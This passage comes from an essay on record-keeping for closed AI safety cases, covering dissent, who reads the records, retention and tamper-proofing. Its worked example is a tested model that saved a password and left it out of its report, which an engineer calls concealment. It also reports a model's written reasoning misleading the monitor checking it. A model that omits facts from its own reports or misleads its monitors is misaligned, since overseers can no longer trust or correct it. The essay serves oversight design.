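| Chance of being wrong | 4% (range 1% to 10%) that the safety committee, knowing all we know by the review date, would say we should have escalated. |
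| Dissent and answer | A test engineer thinks the incomplete report counts as concealment. We checked 50 other runs, and 38 reports left out something harmless that the model had saved. The engineer has read this answer and still disagrees. |
| Who decided, and their interest | The head of agent testing, whose team has to finish before the release on 2 June. A security manager with no part in the release checked the record and agreed. |
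| What would reopen the case | The model uses a saved password outside its task, saves one without an instruction to save things, or gets access to real passwords. |
| Review date | 26 May |

An auditor might side with the engineer. The 38 incomplete reports suggest that the model is careless about reporting in general, but they don't prove that it left out the password by accident. The auditor can make this argument because the team recorded the objection and the figures behind its answer.

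Here is a poor record of the same decision:

> The model saved a credential in a small number of runs. This was consistent with its instructions. We found no evidence of misalignment. The risk is low and we will take no further action.

Each of these sentences is defensible, but the note leaves out the incomplete report, the engineer's objection and the release date. "Consistent with its instructions" sounds like the result of an investigation, but the team could have written it without running any new tests. "A credential" could mean a guest login. If the company gives the model real passwords in July, nobody will have a reason to look at this case again.

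### Who should read it

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that AI developers share different information with different readers. Governments would learn how developers build and use their models. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive safety test results and reports of incidents, including near misses. A developer would receive this information only if it contributed its own. The proposal is about risks and incidents, but the same approach could work for closed cases:

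| Reader | What they would see | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff only | All records | People can write most freely. | Nobody outside can catch a mistake that everyone inside shares. |
| Outside evaluator | Full records, a random sample of one-line cases and the transcripts behind them | The evaluator can compare the reasons with the evidence. | The company usually sets the terms of access. |
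| Regulator on request | Any record it asks for | The regulator can compel a company to answer. | It has to know what to ask for. |
| Public | Yearly figures and summaries of the most important cases | Anyone can follow changes over time. | Readers can't check the summaries. |

The best arrangement would combine all four. An outside evaluator should have routine access, because somebody has to read the transcripts. A regulator should get a one-sentence summary of each record, much as the NRC gets summaries of changes at nuclear plants, and use the summaries to choose which full records to request. The public figures should include how many cases the company closed, how many drew a dissent and how many it later reopened.

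The company should keep full records for as long as it uses the model, plus five years, the period in New York's original RAISE bill. It could keep a full record about a user for five years from the decision. Two years would be enough for one-line reasons, because an annual audit could then sample them twice.

Users' privacy is a reason not to keep everything longer. A person who wrote a violent story at 17 shouldn't have a permanent file at an AI company describing them as a possible killer. But an auditor can't check a reason without the conversation behind it. A reasonable compromise is to store the conversation separately from the note, remove the user's name before an auditor reads it, and delete it when the note is deleted unless a court has ordered the company to keep it.

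Some records will contain dangerous details, such as the step in a weapons protocol that a model got right. The writer can put these in a restricted annex and describe them in general terms in the main record ("the model corrected an error that had stopped two of the experts"). The NRC similarly keeps classified material in a separate system. It also asks dissenters to avoid people's names and use job titles where necessary. The same practice would make a company's records easier to share.

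### Later edits and AI drafts

Once a case is closed, nobody should be able to change the original entry. People who learn new facts should add them under a new date. Under a useful safeguard in the NRC's rules, a manager who wants a panel to add to its report must ask in writing and send the dissenter a copy.

A company can also prove that it has not rewritten its records. Every night it can compute a cryptographic hash of its records, a short code that changes if anyone alters even a comma, and send it to the outside evaluator. The evaluator learns nothing about the contents from the code, but can later check that the records still match it. This would be valuable after a disaster, when people have the strongest motive to alter old records to make themselves look better.

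Reviewers will want AI models to write these records, and that makes sense for some fields, because a model can count runs, find the rule in force and attach the transcripts faster than a person can. But the person who made the decision should write the reason and the estimated chance of being wrong before seeing any draft, because it is easy to accept a fluent explanation that is already written. The record should state which parts a model wrote, and the company should keep the first draft.

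A model should never draft the record of a case about itself. Even a separate copy of the model can judge the case poorly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's written reasoning misled the Claude-based monitor checking it. Models may be more useful as critics, as Mythos 5 was when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. A company could have a different model write the argument for escalation in every full record and require the decision-maker to answer its strongest point.

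### Objections

The most serious objection is that reviewers will escalate too much. If closing a difficult case takes five hours and puts the reviewer's name on the decision, while escalating it takes one click, a tired reviewer will escalate. The committee will then get so many weak cases that it stops reading them carefully. When escalation means calling the police, over-escalation also harms innocent users.

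A company can reduce this incentive by requiring the same record whether or not the reviewer escalates. The reviewer would fill in the facts, the threshold and the evidence before deciding, so neither choice would save much time. Managers should also treat a well-reasoned decision not to escalate as good work, even if it turns out badly. Neither measure removes the problem completely, because a reviewer who escalates still shifts most of the blame to someone else.

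Staff time is a weaker objection when only 1% of cases need full records, but most of the records about models will be due in the weeks before a launch, when the staff who understand the problem are busiest. Writing them for 40 anomalies would take 200 hours. A company that can't spare that time to explain why the anomalies are harmless probably hasn't spent enough time checking whether they are.

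Lawyers will object most to the dissent field, since a plaintiff would want to find a named employee's warning and no legal protection covers it. Omitting the dissent protects the company only to a limited extent, because the employee can still testify and has probably sent emails about it. Including it at least puts the company's answer next to the objection.

The dissenter also takes a risk, as the NRC's experience suggests. The NRC lets an employee file an objection through a manager who keeps their name confidential. In a team of six, colleagues will know who objected anyway, so a company should also let staff send objections directly to its outside evaluator.

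Some people will fill in all nine fields without thinking, and a longer form gives them more room to sound convincing. A company could find out how serious this problem and over-escalation are by having half of its review teams use the full record for six months. It could then ask an outside evaluator to review a mixed sample of cases from both halves, and compare how many each half had wrongly closed and how many it had needlessly escalated.
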